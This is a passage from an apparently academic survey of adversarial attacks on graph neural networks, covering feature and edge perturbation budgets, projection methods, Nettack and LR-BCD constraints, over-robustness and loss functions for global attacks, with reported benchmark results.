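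Raising $\mu$ pulls every value back towards the original, and bisection finds the smallest $\mu$ at which the length of the change is at most $r$. Shortening the change and then clipping is simpler, and the result satisfies both limits because clipping only moves values closer to the original. However, it is not always the nearest point that satisfies them.

A small limit on the change to each feature value can still allow a large total change to a node. Each node in Cora has 1,433 features, so changing every one by 0.01 changes the node's feature vector by a Euclidean length of 0.38. Wang and colleagues scale each node's features to length 1, and on that scale the change would be more than a third as long as the original feature vector.

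A single limit on the whole feature matrix also lets the attacker change some nodes more by changing others less. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) derives the change that moves the final scores furthest for a GCN without the function $\sigma$. This change pushes every node's features in the same direction, by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d_i+1}$, where $d_i$ is the node's number of links, so a node with 99 links receives five times the change of a node with three. The direction depends only on the trained weights, so the attack needs no gradients. A per-node limit would prevent this concentration on well-connected nodes.

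Mafi and colleagues compared their formula with PGD and with a single gradient step on a normal GCN, using a radius of 10 for the whole feature matrix. Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora, has 2,810 nodes and continuous features, so a change of this size spread evenly would have a length of 0.19 per node.

| Accuracy lost by the GCN, in points | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 50.0 | 47.8 |
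| Formula | 57.4 | 43.7 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 76.2 | 64.1 |

Repeating the step clearly helps the attack here. On three small graphs of university web pages, however, the formula did more damage on average than PGD, even though PGD took 40 steps of length $2R/40$ from each of five random starts. On the Wisconsin graph, the GCN misclassified 47.1% of nodes without an attack, 65.9% under PGD and 73.7% under the formula. PGD's result also varied far more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points compared with 2.6 for the formula. A PGD attack on continuous features can therefore miss much of the possible damage even without rounding.

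### Binary features

For binary features, a matrix $F$ records the attacker's choices, with one entry for each of the $K$ features of each node:

$$X' = X + (1 - 2X) \circ F, \qquad F \in \{0,1\}^{N \times K}, \qquad \sum_{i,k} F_{ik} \le \Delta$$

Where $F$ is 1, the formula adds the word if it is missing and deletes it if it is present. The rest of the attack works as it does for edges.

Attacking features takes less computation than attacking edges on large graphs, but not on all the usual test graphs. Wang and colleagues argue that it takes less because the computation grows with the number of nodes times the number of features, not with the square of the number of nodes. However, Cora and Citeseer have more feature entries than pairs of nodes, with 3.9 million entries and 3.7 million pairs in Cora, and 12.3 million entries and 5.5 million pairs in Citeseer. Pubmed, with 500 features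 per node, has 9.9 million entries and 194 million pairs.

The relaxation is less of a problem for features than for edges. In a GCN without $\sigma$, each feature flip changes a node's margin against a given rival class by a fixed amount, regardless of the other flips. The best fractional solution is therefore to make the $\Delta$ most harmful flips at full value, which leaves no relaxation gap. Adding $\sigma$ reintroduces the gap, but feature flips still don't change the link counts, which removes one source of nonlinearity.

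Mafi and colleagues use a looser relaxation. They let the attacker make any change up to the Euclidean length of $\Delta$ flips, which is $\sqrt{\Delta}$ because each flip changes an entry by 1. For 25 flips the limit is 5. An attacker could reach this limit by changing every entry in Cora by 0.0025, but the absolute changes would then add up to about 9,850, which the budget on the sum doesn't allow. The best attack under their relaxation therefore doesn't indicate what 25 real flips can do. For binary data, they convert that attack into flips by ranking the entries.

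They tested a local version on 40 nodes per dataset that the GCN had classified correctly, and compared it with Nettack.

| Targets misclassified after word flips | 1 flip | 3 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, formula | 13.0% | 20.0% | 23.0% |
| Cora, Nettack | 8.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| Citeseer, formula | 8.5% | 14.0% | 19.5% |
| Citeseer, Nettack | 5.5% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

The first flip on Cora had more effect than the next four combined, probably because some targets had very small margins. In these runs the attacker changed the target's own words. When the attacker could change only the neighbours' words, the formula still succeeded on 19.0% of Cora targets after five flips, so protecting a node's own text defends it only partly.

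### Features computed from text

Many recent graph models replace word indicators with embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes from each node's text. PGD runs on these vectors as on any other continuous features. But someone attacking a real system edits the text, and the vector that PGD finds may not correspond to any text. Texts are discrete, so their embeddings are separate points, and a small ball around one embedding may contain no other text's embedding.

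*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) avoids optimising embeddings directly, partly because of this risk. The attack adds new nodes to the graph before training, assigns each one a class, and samples its vector from those of existing nodes in that class. The vector then resembles the model's usual inputs, but a node that copies an existing vector also copies the content of an existing document. An evolutionary search chooses the classes and links. It keeps the candidates that most disturb nearby predictions and have the highest PageRank, a measure of how central a node is, then recombines and randomly alters them.

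PGD on embeddings is still useful for testing the GNN separately from the language model. If it causes an error, the GNN is sensitive to that vector. To show that an author could cause the same error by rewriting a document, the attacker has to find an actual text and run it through the language model.

### Feature attacks on a GCN and a hardened variant

Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, tested feature attacks on several models, including a standard GCN and their own variant, GCORN, which keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal to limit how much a change in the features can grow from layer to layer. They normalised the features and treated them all as continuous, including Cora's binary word features. One attack added Gaussian noise with scale $\psi$ to every feature value, and another was white-box PGD with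 a perturbation rate of 15%. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Features per node | GCN, noise $\psi=0.5$ | GCN, noise $\psi=1$ | GCN, PGD | GCORN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | 68.4% | 41.7% | 54.1% | 71.1% |
| Citeseer | 3,703 | 57.8% | 38.2% | 52.3% | 65.6% |
| Pubmed | 500 | 68.3% | 60.1% | 66.1% | 72.3% |
| CS (co-authors) | 6,805 | 85.3% | 69.9% | 71.3% | 79.6% |
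| OGBN-Arxiv | 128 | 68.2% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 68.1% |

On the original Cora graph, the GCN's accuracy was 79.2% and GCORN's was 78.8%, so PGD lowered the GCN's accuracy by 25 points and GCORN's by about 8.

The stronger noise did more damage than PGD on all five datasets, but this does not show that random changes work better than chosen ones. Noise with $\psi = 1$ on 1,433 features has a typical Euclidean length of 38 per node, which is large, and the PGD rate is in a different unit, so the two settings can't be compared directly. A fair test of whether the gradient helps would use noise of the same length as the PGD change.

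PGD's lead over the weaker noise was 14 points on Cora and CS, 5.5 on Citeseer, 2.2 on Pubmed and 0.7 on OGBN-Arxiv. Pubmed and OGBN-Arxiv, where the lead was smallest, have the fewest features per node. This fits the explanation given for image attacks, that many small changes in chosen directions add up, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

Abbahaddou and colleagues also ran Nettack on 40 nodes per dataset that the model had classified correctly before the attack. On Cora, the GCN still classified 60.9% of them correctly afterward, and GCORN 68.3%.

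For graph classification, they tested a GCN on three protein and molecule datasets, with $\psi = 0.5$ for the noise and a budget of 0.2 for PGD. PGD lowered the GCN's accuracy from 73.4% to 56.7% on PROTEINS, from 75.8% to 61.8% on D&D and from 75.7% to 54.9% on NCI1. The noise lowered it by 5 to 9 points. Both attacks reduced GCORN's accuracy less than the GCN's on all three datasets, but PGD still reduced it by 8 to 12 points.

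### Whether feature changes can replace edge flips

If feature changes could have every effect that edge flips have, a tester could skip the edges. Wang and colleagues train their model against feature changes alone on roughly these grounds. They state a theorem for a GCN without $\sigma$: for any change to the edges, some change to the features produces the same output. With two layers, $\hat{A}$ for the original graph and $\hat{A}'$ for the changed one, this requires

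$$\hat{A}^2 (X + \delta) W = \hat{A}'^2 X W$$

If $\hat{A}$ has an inverse, $\delta = \hat{A}^{-2}\hat{A}'^2 X - X$ solves the equation. Their proof uses a pseudo-inverse, which exists for every matrix but does not always give a solution. Two documents linked only to each other are a counterexample. The model averages the two documents' features for each of them, so their outputs are identical whatever the features are. Deleting the link lets the outputs differ, so no feature change can reproduce the effect of the deletion.

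They also tested the idea on Cora by flipping random edges and searching for feature changes that reproduced the GCN's new output. The search reduced the mean squared difference between the outputs from 0.30 to 0.01, so feature changes can imitate typical flips well. But the search they describe doesn't limit the size of the feature change. Imitating a flip that uses one unit of an edge budget might take a feature change far larger than any reasonable limit would allow, which is a good reason to attack edges as well.

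### What one edge is worth in features

Suppose each node has three features, and a node averages its own features with those of three neighbours. The attacker wants to raise the score of a wrong class, which is a weighted sum of the averaged features with weights $(2, -1, 1)$. Changing each of one neighbour's features by at most 0.1 raises the score by at most $0.1 \times (2+1+1)/4 = 0.1$, since that neighbour contributes a quarter of the average. Changing all four nodes this way raises it by at most 0.4.

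Now suppose the four nodes have a mean score of 0.5 and the attacker links the node to another with a score of 2.0. The new score is $(4 \times 0.5 + 2.0)/5 = 0.8$, a rise of 0.3. This is the same rise as from the maximum feature change at three nodes. If the limit per feature were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the new edge would equal the maximum change at only one and a half nodes.

The gradient is also more accurate for the features. The score is linear in them, so the predicted effect is exact. For the new edge, the gradient at weight 0 is 0.375, but adding the whole edge raises the score by only 0.3, because the edge also increases the number of nodes in the average.

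Experiments on real data give only a rough idea of how many word flips have the same effect as one edge change. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, PGD misled a GCN on 29.3% of Cora targets with one edge change each. In the tests by Mafi and colleagues, five word flips succeeded on at most 23.0%. One edge change may therefore have more effect than five word flips on Cora, although the two groups chose their targets and trained their GCNs differently.

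### Joint attacks with separate or shared budgets

A joint attack changes edges and features in one search. With separate budgets, such as 50 edge flips and a maximum change of 0.1 per feature, the attacker projects the edge variables and the features separately. This gives the exact joint projection because the squared distance to the allowed set is the sum of an edge part and a feature part, and each budget restricts only its own variables.

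Ngo and colleagues define a single budget that covers both kinds of change:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{v} |X_{uv} - X'_{uv}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

In the feature term, $u$ is a node and $v$ is one of its features. For binary data, each term counts flips. The attacker can combine all edge and feature variables into one long vector and handle it the way the edge attack handles its flips, with the same penalty $\mu$ for every entry.

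This budget makes a word as expensive as an edge. Abbahaddou and colleagues leave the rate open by defining the distance between two graphs as $\alpha$ times the difference in structure plus $\beta$ times the difference in features. In a flip budget, a word can cost $c$ times as much as an edge. The projection then subtracts $\mu$ from the edge variables and $c\mu$ from the word variables. With two possible edge flips, two possible word flips and a budget of 1, the price changes the outcome as follows:

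| Flip | After the gradient step | Projected, $c=1$ | Projected, $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Edge 2 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Word 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Word 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget used | | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When changing a word uses as much of the budget as changing an edge, $\mu$ is 0.3. When it uses half as much, $\mu$ is 0.27. This frees some of the budget, so the edge variables rise slightly too. No value of $c$ is right for every graph, and a tester who uses a shared budget should report how the attack divided it between edges and features.

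Edge and feature gradients can differ greatly in size. With separate budgets, the attacker can handle this by choosing a step size for each. With a shared budget, the difference matters because a gradient ten times larger means that the same small change raises the loss ten times as much. Rescaling both gradients to the same length would remove this information and could use budget on features that do little harm. Without rescaling, however, a few large edge gradients can increase the amount the projection subtracts from each variable so much that every word variable becomes zero. The word variables then become positive again only if their gradient steps later exceed the amount subtracted.

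The attacker can update edges and features at the same time or in alternation. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) proposes alternation for transaction networks, where the features belong to the edges and include amounts and times. One step updates the structure with the features fixed, the next the features with the structure fixed, and each projects onto its own budget. A simultaneous step computes both gradients in one backpropagation pass, so it takes about half the computation per round, but it ignores how the two changes affect each other.

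Edge and feature changes can weaken each other. In the averaging example, the new edge adds 0.3 and the full change to one neighbour adds 0.1, but together they add 0.38, because the new edge reduces each neighbour's share from a quarter to a fifth. They can also depend on each other. Changing the features of a node too far away to influence the target has no effect, so its feature gradient is zero until the edge variable that connects it rises above zero. An alternating attack on one node should therefore probably start with the edges.

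### Experiments with edges, features and both

A joint attack with the full edge budget and the full feature budget can leave either one unused, so its best result is at least as damaging as the best result of either attack alone. If a joint run does less damage than one of the single attacks, that suggests the search was poor or the set-ups differed.

Abbahaddou and colleagues found that attacking edges and features together was weaker than attacking edges alone on Cora and Citeseer, but stronger on Pubmed. For the joint test, they flipped 10% of edges with Meta-Self, using a surrogate, and then added Gaussian noise to the features. GCN accuracy was 76.7% on Cora, 68.7% on Citeseer and 47.0% on Pubmed, compared with 73.0%, 63.2% and 60.7% when they changed only edges with Meta-Self at the same budget. The joint test used a noise scale of 5, but feature noise alone had reduced accuracy on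 Cora to 68.4% at a scale of 0.5, so the two scales can hardly mean the same thing. Because the noise was random, the test also did not optimise the edge and feature changes jointly.

In their separate PGD attacks, accuracy on Cora was 76.7% after attacking 10% of edges and 54.1% after attacking features at a rate of 15%. This is weak evidence that features are the easier target, because the 10% and 15% measure different things and the edge attack had surprisingly little effect. In 2019, Xu and colleagues lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by about ten points with half as many edge flips.

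Ma and colleagues compared text, edge and combined attacks on a model that encodes text with a language model and passes the vectors to a GNN. All the attacks were made before training. The text column shows the result of the best of three attacks that rewrote every node's text. The edge column shows the result of PR-BCD, the version of PGD that samples blocks of possible edges. The edge and new-node columns use the largest of three budgets.

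| Accuracy after the attack | None | Text only | Edges only | New nodes with links and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 62.0% |
| Pubmed | 71.7% | 71.8% | 65.0% | 42.1% |
| WikiCS | 76.3% | 74.3% | 67.4% | 61.4% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 75.4% | 72.1% | 72.4% | 66.6% |
| OGBN-Products | 83.5% | 75.5% | 77.9% | 69.1% |

The combined attack did by far the most damage, which Ma and colleagues attribute to optimising links and features jointly. But it also added nodes, unlike the text and edge attacks. On Cora, a version of Nettack adapted to add nodes lowered accuracy to 62.6%, almost as far as the combined attack did. On WikiCS, an attack that worked through the text of the new nodes lowered it to 61.0%, slightly further than the combined attack. Most of the gap in the table therefore seems to come from adding nodes.

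A cleaner experiment would run PGD on edges, on features and on both, against the same trained model and with the same budgets. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* lists this comparison as future work. It also lists the question of training, since a model trained only against rewired transactions may remain vulnerable to changed amounts and times.

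## Which changes count as small: limits beyond a total count

A budget of 5% of the edges is small for the whole graph, but the attacker can use all of it on a few nodes. Gosch and colleagues' *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* uses a version of Cora with 5,278 edges, so 5% allows 263 flips. If a document has two links, two flips delete them and two more connect it to new neighbours that the attacker chooses. The attacker can do this to 65 such documents, or delete both links of a single document and give it 261 new ones.

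Attacks do concentrate their flips in this way. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with budgets of 10% and 25%. They report that most of the nodes they fooled had received more flips than they originally had links. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three links, although the average is 5.68. (The paper puts a 5% budget on Cora-ML at 798 flips, which counts every edge twice. The correct figure is 399, still 70 times the average number of links.)

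A fixed count also affects nodes unequally, since one flip equals half the links of a node with two links but 1% of the links of a node with a hundred. Ngo and colleagues find that nodes with many links are harder to attack, and warn that attacks look stronger than they are because the usual choice of targets includes too few of these nodes. They therefore add to their targets the ten correctly classified nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest. Their 2026 benchmark still defines the budget as a single total.

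### Ruling out individual changes

The simplest extra limit is a mask, a list of the changes that the attacker may consider. Zügner and colleagues define a set of attacker nodes. An edge may change only if at least one of its ends is in the set, and features may change only at nodes in the set. In PGD, the tester leaves out the variables for all other changes, and the projection works as before. With five attacker nodes, 13,525 of Cora's 3.7 million node pairs remain. A node outside the set can gain or lose at most five edges, but this limit doesn't apply to attacker nodes.

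Many domain-specific rules are also masks. Nobody can add an entry to a published paper's reference list, so a realistic mask for a citation network would allow only links from new papers. This mask would rule out most of the edge flips in experiments on Cora.

Nettack's rule for adding words also works as a mask. Zügner and colleagues build a second graph in which two words share a link if they occur together in some document. Let $S_u$ be the words originally in document $u$, $d_j$ the number of words linked to word $j$, and $E_{ij}$ equal to 1 if words $i$ and $j$ share a link. The attacker may add word $i$ only if

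$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} > \sigma$$

The left side is the probability of reaching word $i$ by picking one of the document's words at random and following a random link from it. The threshold $\sigma$ is half the highest value possible for that document. For example, if a document contains two words, a specialised one with 4 links and a common one with 20, a new word linked to both has the highest possible probability, $(1/4 + 1/20)/2 = 0.15$, so the threshold is 0.075. A word linked only to the specialised word has a probability of 0.125 and passes, while a word linked only to the common one has a probability of 0.025 and fails. The attacker may always delete words.

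In papers on neural networks, the words Nettack changed under this rule included "probabilistic" and "bayesian", while without the rule they included "efforts" and "david". But the rule compares each new word only with the paper's original words, so an attacker can still add two words that have never occurred together.

Molecules need rules about combinations of changes. A carbon atom forms four bonds, so whether it can gain one depends on whether it loses another. If every edge is a single bond and atom $i$ can form at most $v_i$ bonds, the rule is

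$$d_i + \sum_j C_{ij}\, s_{ij} \le v_i$$

where $d_i$ is now the atom's current number of bonds, and $C_{ij}$ is +1 for a missing bond and −1 for an existing one, as in the edge attack. This is a linear limit, which a projection can handle in principle. Other requirements, such as that the molecule stay in one piece, have no such simple form. The tester can check them on the whole graphs drawn at the end and discard the invalid ones.

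Atoms also have no fixed numbering. Abbahaddou and colleagues therefore define the distance between two graphs as the smallest difference over all ways of renumbering the nodes. This distance is never larger than the difference under the original numbering, so a PGD attack that keeps the original numbering and stays within a limit also satisfies that limit under their definition.

### Testing the degree distribution

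Zügner and colleagues also wanted the changed graph to look ordinary as a whole. In many real networks, the share of nodes with $x$ links falls roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, a pattern called a power law. Nettack estimates the exponent from the $n$ nodes that have at least $d_{\min}$ links:

$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{i} \ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}$$

Nettack fits a power law to the node degrees of the original graph, to those of the changed graph, and to the two lists combined. If both graphs follow the same power law, one exponent fits the combined list about as well as two exponents fit the separate lists. The test statistic $\Lambda$ is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two fits, and Nettack allows a flip only if $\Lambda$ stays below 0.004. For two random samples from the same power law, $\Lambda$ would exceed that value 95% of the time. A conventional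 test at the 5% level would reject a shared power law only if $\Lambda$ exceeded 3.84.

The test strictly limits changes to node degrees, but it doesn't check which nodes are linked. An attacker can replace the links a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b. This takes four flips and leaves every node's degree unchanged, so $\Lambda$ is zero. *Revisiting Robustness* (Gosch et al.) points out that repeating such swaps can rewire the entire graph. The test therefore stops an attacker from adding 261 links to the document that has two, but not from replacing both of its neighbours.

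Nettack makes one flip at a time, so it can discard any flip that would fail the degree test. PGD updates all the variables at once, and $\Lambda$ is not a sum over flips, so the usual projection cannot enforce the limit. A tester could compute $\Lambda$ from fractional degrees and subtract a multiple of it from the attack loss, or apply the test to the graphs sampled at the end. Only testing the sampled graphs guarantees that the result meets the limit. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025), which uses Nettack to attack models that find groups in networks, still relies on Nettack's degree and word tests.

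### A cap for every node

A cap per node deals with the document with two links directly. It adds one limit for each node to the total budget:

$$\sum_j s_{ij} \le \Delta_i \quad \text{for every node } i$$

Attacks on single nodes already had such caps. Gosch and colleagues introduced LR-BCD (locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent) as the first attack on many nodes at once to combine per-node caps with a total budget. They set each cap to half the node's links, rounded down, or a quarter on OGBN-Arxiv. The half rule allows one flip at a node with two or three links and none at a node with one link.

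Each flip counts against the caps at both of its ends, which rules out some of the most effective flips. *DeepInsight* (2021) found that in sparse networks such as Cora, Nettack tends to link its target to nodes with few links, which are the neighbours that a GCN weights most heavily. Under the half rule, the attacker cannot link the target to a node that has only one link.

Counting each flip twice also makes the projection harder. Besides the common amount $\mu$ that enforces the total budget, every node now needs a number of its own:

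$$s_{uv} = \mathrm{clip}(a_{uv} - \mu - \lambda_u - \lambda_v,\, 0,\, 1)$$

Raising $\lambda_u$ until node $u$ is within its cap lowers every flip at $u$. This leaves more room under the caps of the nodes at the other ends of those flips, so their values of $\lambda$ may have to fall, which then changes the flips at their neighbours. If each change counted against only one node, as a word flip does, a separate bisection could find each node's $\lambda_u$ for a given $\mu$. The problem is still convex and has an exact solution, but PGD would have to find it again after each of several hundred steps.

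LR-BCD uses a greedy approximation instead. It extends the attack by Geisler and colleagues that works on one random block of possible edges at a time. After each gradient step, it goes through the flips in the block from largest value to smallest. If a flip's value, clipped to at most 1, fits within the total budget and the budgets of both nodes, LR-BCD keeps that value and subtracts it from all three budgets. The paper's pseudocode skips a flip that only partly fits, but the main text gives it a reduced value.

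The difference from an exact projection is easy to see with three nodes, a cap of 1 for each and a total budget of 2:

| Flip | After the gradient step | Nearest allowed point | Greedy, skipping flips that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| u–v | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| u–w | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| v–w | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance moved | | 0.54 | 1.06 |

The greedy result is twice as far away. But any two of these flips share a node, so the attacker can make only one, and the greedy result is close to that outcome. The exact projection spreads the value over three half flips, which may round badly. At the end of the search, LR-BCD repeats the procedure, counting every flip as a full unit, to obtain a graph with no fractional flips that stays within all the caps, whereas independent random draws would have to satisfy thousands of caps at once.

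Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN without the test nodes, fixed its weights, and compared attacks on it with and without caps. The budget is a percentage of half the attacked nodes' total number of links. The table shows accuracy averaged over three splits.

| GCN accuracy | No attack | 10%, no caps | 10%, caps | 25%, no caps | 25%, caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.9% | 59.1% | 60.8% | 44.1% | 47.9% |
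| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 38.0% | 48.5% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 51.7% | 54.7% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
| Pubmed | 77.4% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 39.3% | 52.8% |

The caps make little difference on Cora but a large difference on Pubmed at the higher budget. Most of the damage remains with the caps on all four networks, so the GCN's weakness does not depend on completely rewired neighbourhoods.

However, the two searches may not be equally good. A graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, fell to 29.4% on Citeseer at the 25% budget with caps, but only to 35.7% without them. Every graph that satisfies the caps is also allowed without them, so the search without caps missed a more harmful attack. A tester who wants the worst case under a total budget should therefore run both attacks and keep the stronger result.

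### When the correct answer changes

Gosch and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Robustness* that a few flips can also change a node's most plausible class. If a model keeps its original prediction after such a change, it is wrong, but a robustness test counts it as a success. They call this over-robustness.

The experiment uses synthetic graphs because measuring this directly requires knowing the exact rule that connects links to classes, which nobody knows for Cora. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes are linked with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, which gives each node about as many same-class and different-class links as in Cora. Every node also has 21 random features, and a parameter $K$ sets the distance between the two classes' average features in standard deviations. Because the researchers know these probabilities, they can calculate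 the most probable class of any node from its links, its features and the other nodes' labels, and no classifier can be right more often than one that always picks this class.

In this calculation, a few added links can change which class is more probable for a node. Each link to a node of one class multiplies the odds of that class by $0.63/0.15 = 4.2$. If the features are uninformative and the classes are equal in size, a node with two links to its own class belongs to it with odds of about 18 to 1. Two added links to the other class make the odds even, and a third makes the other class 4.2 times as probable as the node's own. Features can outweigh the added links. For a node with typical features, they change the odds by less than one link does at $K = 1.5$ and by about as much as three links do at $K = 3$.

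Gosch and colleagues added 1,000 nodes, one at a time, to each of ten graphs for every value of $K$. They linked each new node to nodes of the other class and checked whether its most probable class had changed.

| $K$ | Best accuracy from features alone | Class changed after 1 added link | After 2 | After as many as the node had | After two more than it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 11.2% | 31.2% | 60.0% | 100% |
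| 1.5 | 76.5% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 49.1% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

The last column matters because Zügner and colleagues used similar budgets to attack single nodes in 2018. When links carry much of the information, an attack of that size changes the correct answer for most nodes.

LR-BCD's cap of half the node's links reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In the synthetic graphs, if the features are uninformative, the cap preserves the node's most probable class as long as fewer than a quarter of its links lead to the other class. A node with four links therefore fails this condition if even one of them leads to the other class.

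Gosch and colleagues measure over-robustness by counting the changes a model withstands at each node, relative to the node's number of links, and calculating what share of this resistance lies beyond the point where the correct class changes. For a GCN at $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to the node's number of links, the share was 30.3% under a weak attack that linked each node to the most similar nodes of the other class. The share was 11.4% under Nettack, because this stronger attack more often causes an error before the correct class changes. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which passes known labels along the links, lowered the share under the weak attack to 20.9%.

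The evidence from real graphs is indirect. On Cora-ML, a GCN's prediction for a node with one link typically survived more than ten added links to nodes of a single wrong class. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness in the most resistant nodes but cannot confirm it without knowing the correct labels. Training can make over-robustness worse. In the LR-BCD experiments, a model trained on a small social network against attacks without caps learned almost to ignore the links, but it continued to use them when trained with caps.

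One can reply that links are only evidence about a node's class. A fraudster who buys links to honest customers is still a fraudster, and a bank still wants to catch him. But if the data now suggest that he is honest, no classifier with the same information could be expected to catch him, and the error is due to a limit of the data rather than a flaw in the model.

The objection also matters less for comparing models than for judging one model's robustness. Gosch and colleagues found that excluding changes that altered the correct class didn't affect the ranking of models under strong attacks, but could change it significantly under weak ones.

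## Attacking all nodes of a large graph: the choice of loss and the memory cost

A global attack shares one budget among many nodes, so the gradient of its loss has to select which of them to attack. Attacks on images don't require such a selection, and cross-entropy works well for them. On large graphs, Geisler and colleagues often saw an attack raise the average cross-entropy while accuracy hardly fell.

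### Why cross-entropy can rise without new errors

Cross-entropy keeps rising after the model has misclassified a node. In a two-class problem, lowering the probability of the true class from 0.3 to 0.01 raises cross-entropy from 1.2 to 4.6 without causing a new error, while lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 causes a new error but raises cross-entropy by only 0.04. An attack that maximises the average cross-entropy therefore gains most from nodes that the model already misclassifies.

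Geisler and colleagues showed this with a one-layer GCN on directed graphs, where each edge flip affects exactly one node. On Pubmed, with a budget of 1% of the edges, the attack with cross-entropy used much of its budget on nodes that were already misclassified. In several runs, accuracy fell during the first iterations and then recovered almost completely while cross-entropy kept rising. The effect was weaker in the usual setting of two- or three-layer GCNs on undirected graphs. In that setting, a flip affects the nodes at both ends of the edge and spreads to others, so some of the damage reaches correctly classified nodes by accident.

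### Four losses and their gradients

Let $z_c$ be the score of class $c$, $c^*$ the true class, $p_{c^*}$ its probability and $m = z_{c^*} - \max_{c \ne c^*} z_c$ the margin. The attack maximises one of these losses:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_{c^*} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CW} = \min(-m,\, 0)$$

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \frac{1}{|V^+|}\sum_{i \in V^+} -\log p^{(i)}_{c^*} \qquad\qquad \text{tanh margin} = \tanh(-m)$$

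CE is cross-entropy, and CW is the Carlini-Wagner loss, which comes from attacks on images. Xu and colleagues used CW as their margin loss in 2019. Geisler and colleagues proposed masked cross-entropy (MCE) and the tanh margin for global attacks. MCE averages only over $V^+$, the nodes that the model currently classifies correctly, while the other three losses average over all the attacked nodes. All four need class labels, true or predicted, whereas attacks that maximise the representation shift do not.

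The gradient for an edge flip is how much the flip lowers a node's margin $m$ multiplied by how fast the loss rises as the margin falls. Only the second factor depends on the choice of loss. With two classes, it is $1 - p_{c^*}$ for cross-entropy. For masked cross-entropy, it is the same while the node is classified correctly and 0 afterwards. For the Carlini-Wagner loss, it is 1 while the node is classified correctly and 0 afterwards, and for the tanh margin it is $1 - \tanh^2 m$.

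The table gives this second factor for three nodes, before averaging. Their margins in terms of probability are −0.4, 0.05 and 0.8.

| | Node A | Node B | Node C | Largest for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin in probability | −0.4 | 0.05 | 0.8 | |
| Probability of the true class | 0.30 | 0.525 | 0.90 | |
| Margin in scores, $m$ | −0.85 | 0.10 | 2.20 | |
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.10 | A |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 | B and C |
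| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.48 | 0.10 | B |
| Tanh margin | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.05 | B |

Suppose the budget allows one flip, which can lower the score margin of any one node by 0.3. Only an attack on node B produces a new error. But attacking A raises the summed cross-entropy by 0.22, while attacking B raises it by 0.15, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy targets A. The Carlini-Wagner loss rules out A, but its gradient is the same for B and C. A whole flip raises this loss by 0.30 at C but only by 0.10 at B, where it reaches its maximum of 0. Misclassifying C would take eight such flips, so an attack with a budget of seven could use all of them on C and cause no error.

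Geisler and colleagues derive two conditions for a good loss from this. It should have no gradient for misclassified nodes, and its gradient should be largest for the correctly classified nodes nearest the decision boundary, where the margin is zero. They prove that a greedy attack guided by such a loss is optimal if the attacked nodes don't influence each other and the number of flips needed to misclassify a node depends only on its margin and grows with it. The proof uses an exchange argument. If an attack targeted a node with a large margin and left out a correctly classified one with a smaller margin, swapping the two would take no more flips and cause just as many errors.

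In real graphs, the number of flips needed also depends on a node's links, but the second assumption nearly holds for small budgets. On Cora-ML, one flip was enough for each of the 22.9% of nodes with the smallest margins. That is roughly 600 nodes, more than the 399 flips a 5% budget allows.

### Why masked cross-entropy suits greedy attacks better than PGD

Masked cross-entropy meets both conditions when there are two classes and approximately meets them when there are more. It greatly strengthened the greedy attack but hardly improved PGD. Geisler and colleagues attribute much of this difference to PGD's projection, which subtracts the same amount from every flip variable whenever the budget is exceeded.

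Suppose the model misclassifies a node once a certain flip variable exceeds 0.6. While the node is classified correctly, each gradient step adds 0.10 to the variable and each projection subtracts 0.04. Starting at 0.55, the variable rises to 0.61 and the node is misclassified. Its gradient is then zero, but the projection still subtracts 0.04, so the variable falls to 0.57 and the node is classified correctly again. The next values are 0.63 and 0.59. The node oscillates around the decision boundary, and the final random draw may well leave the flip out. The Carlini-Wagner loss has the same problem, and in one run using it, accuracy swung around 70% after the first 25 iterations. A greedy attack avoids this because it makes each flip in full and rarely returns to it.

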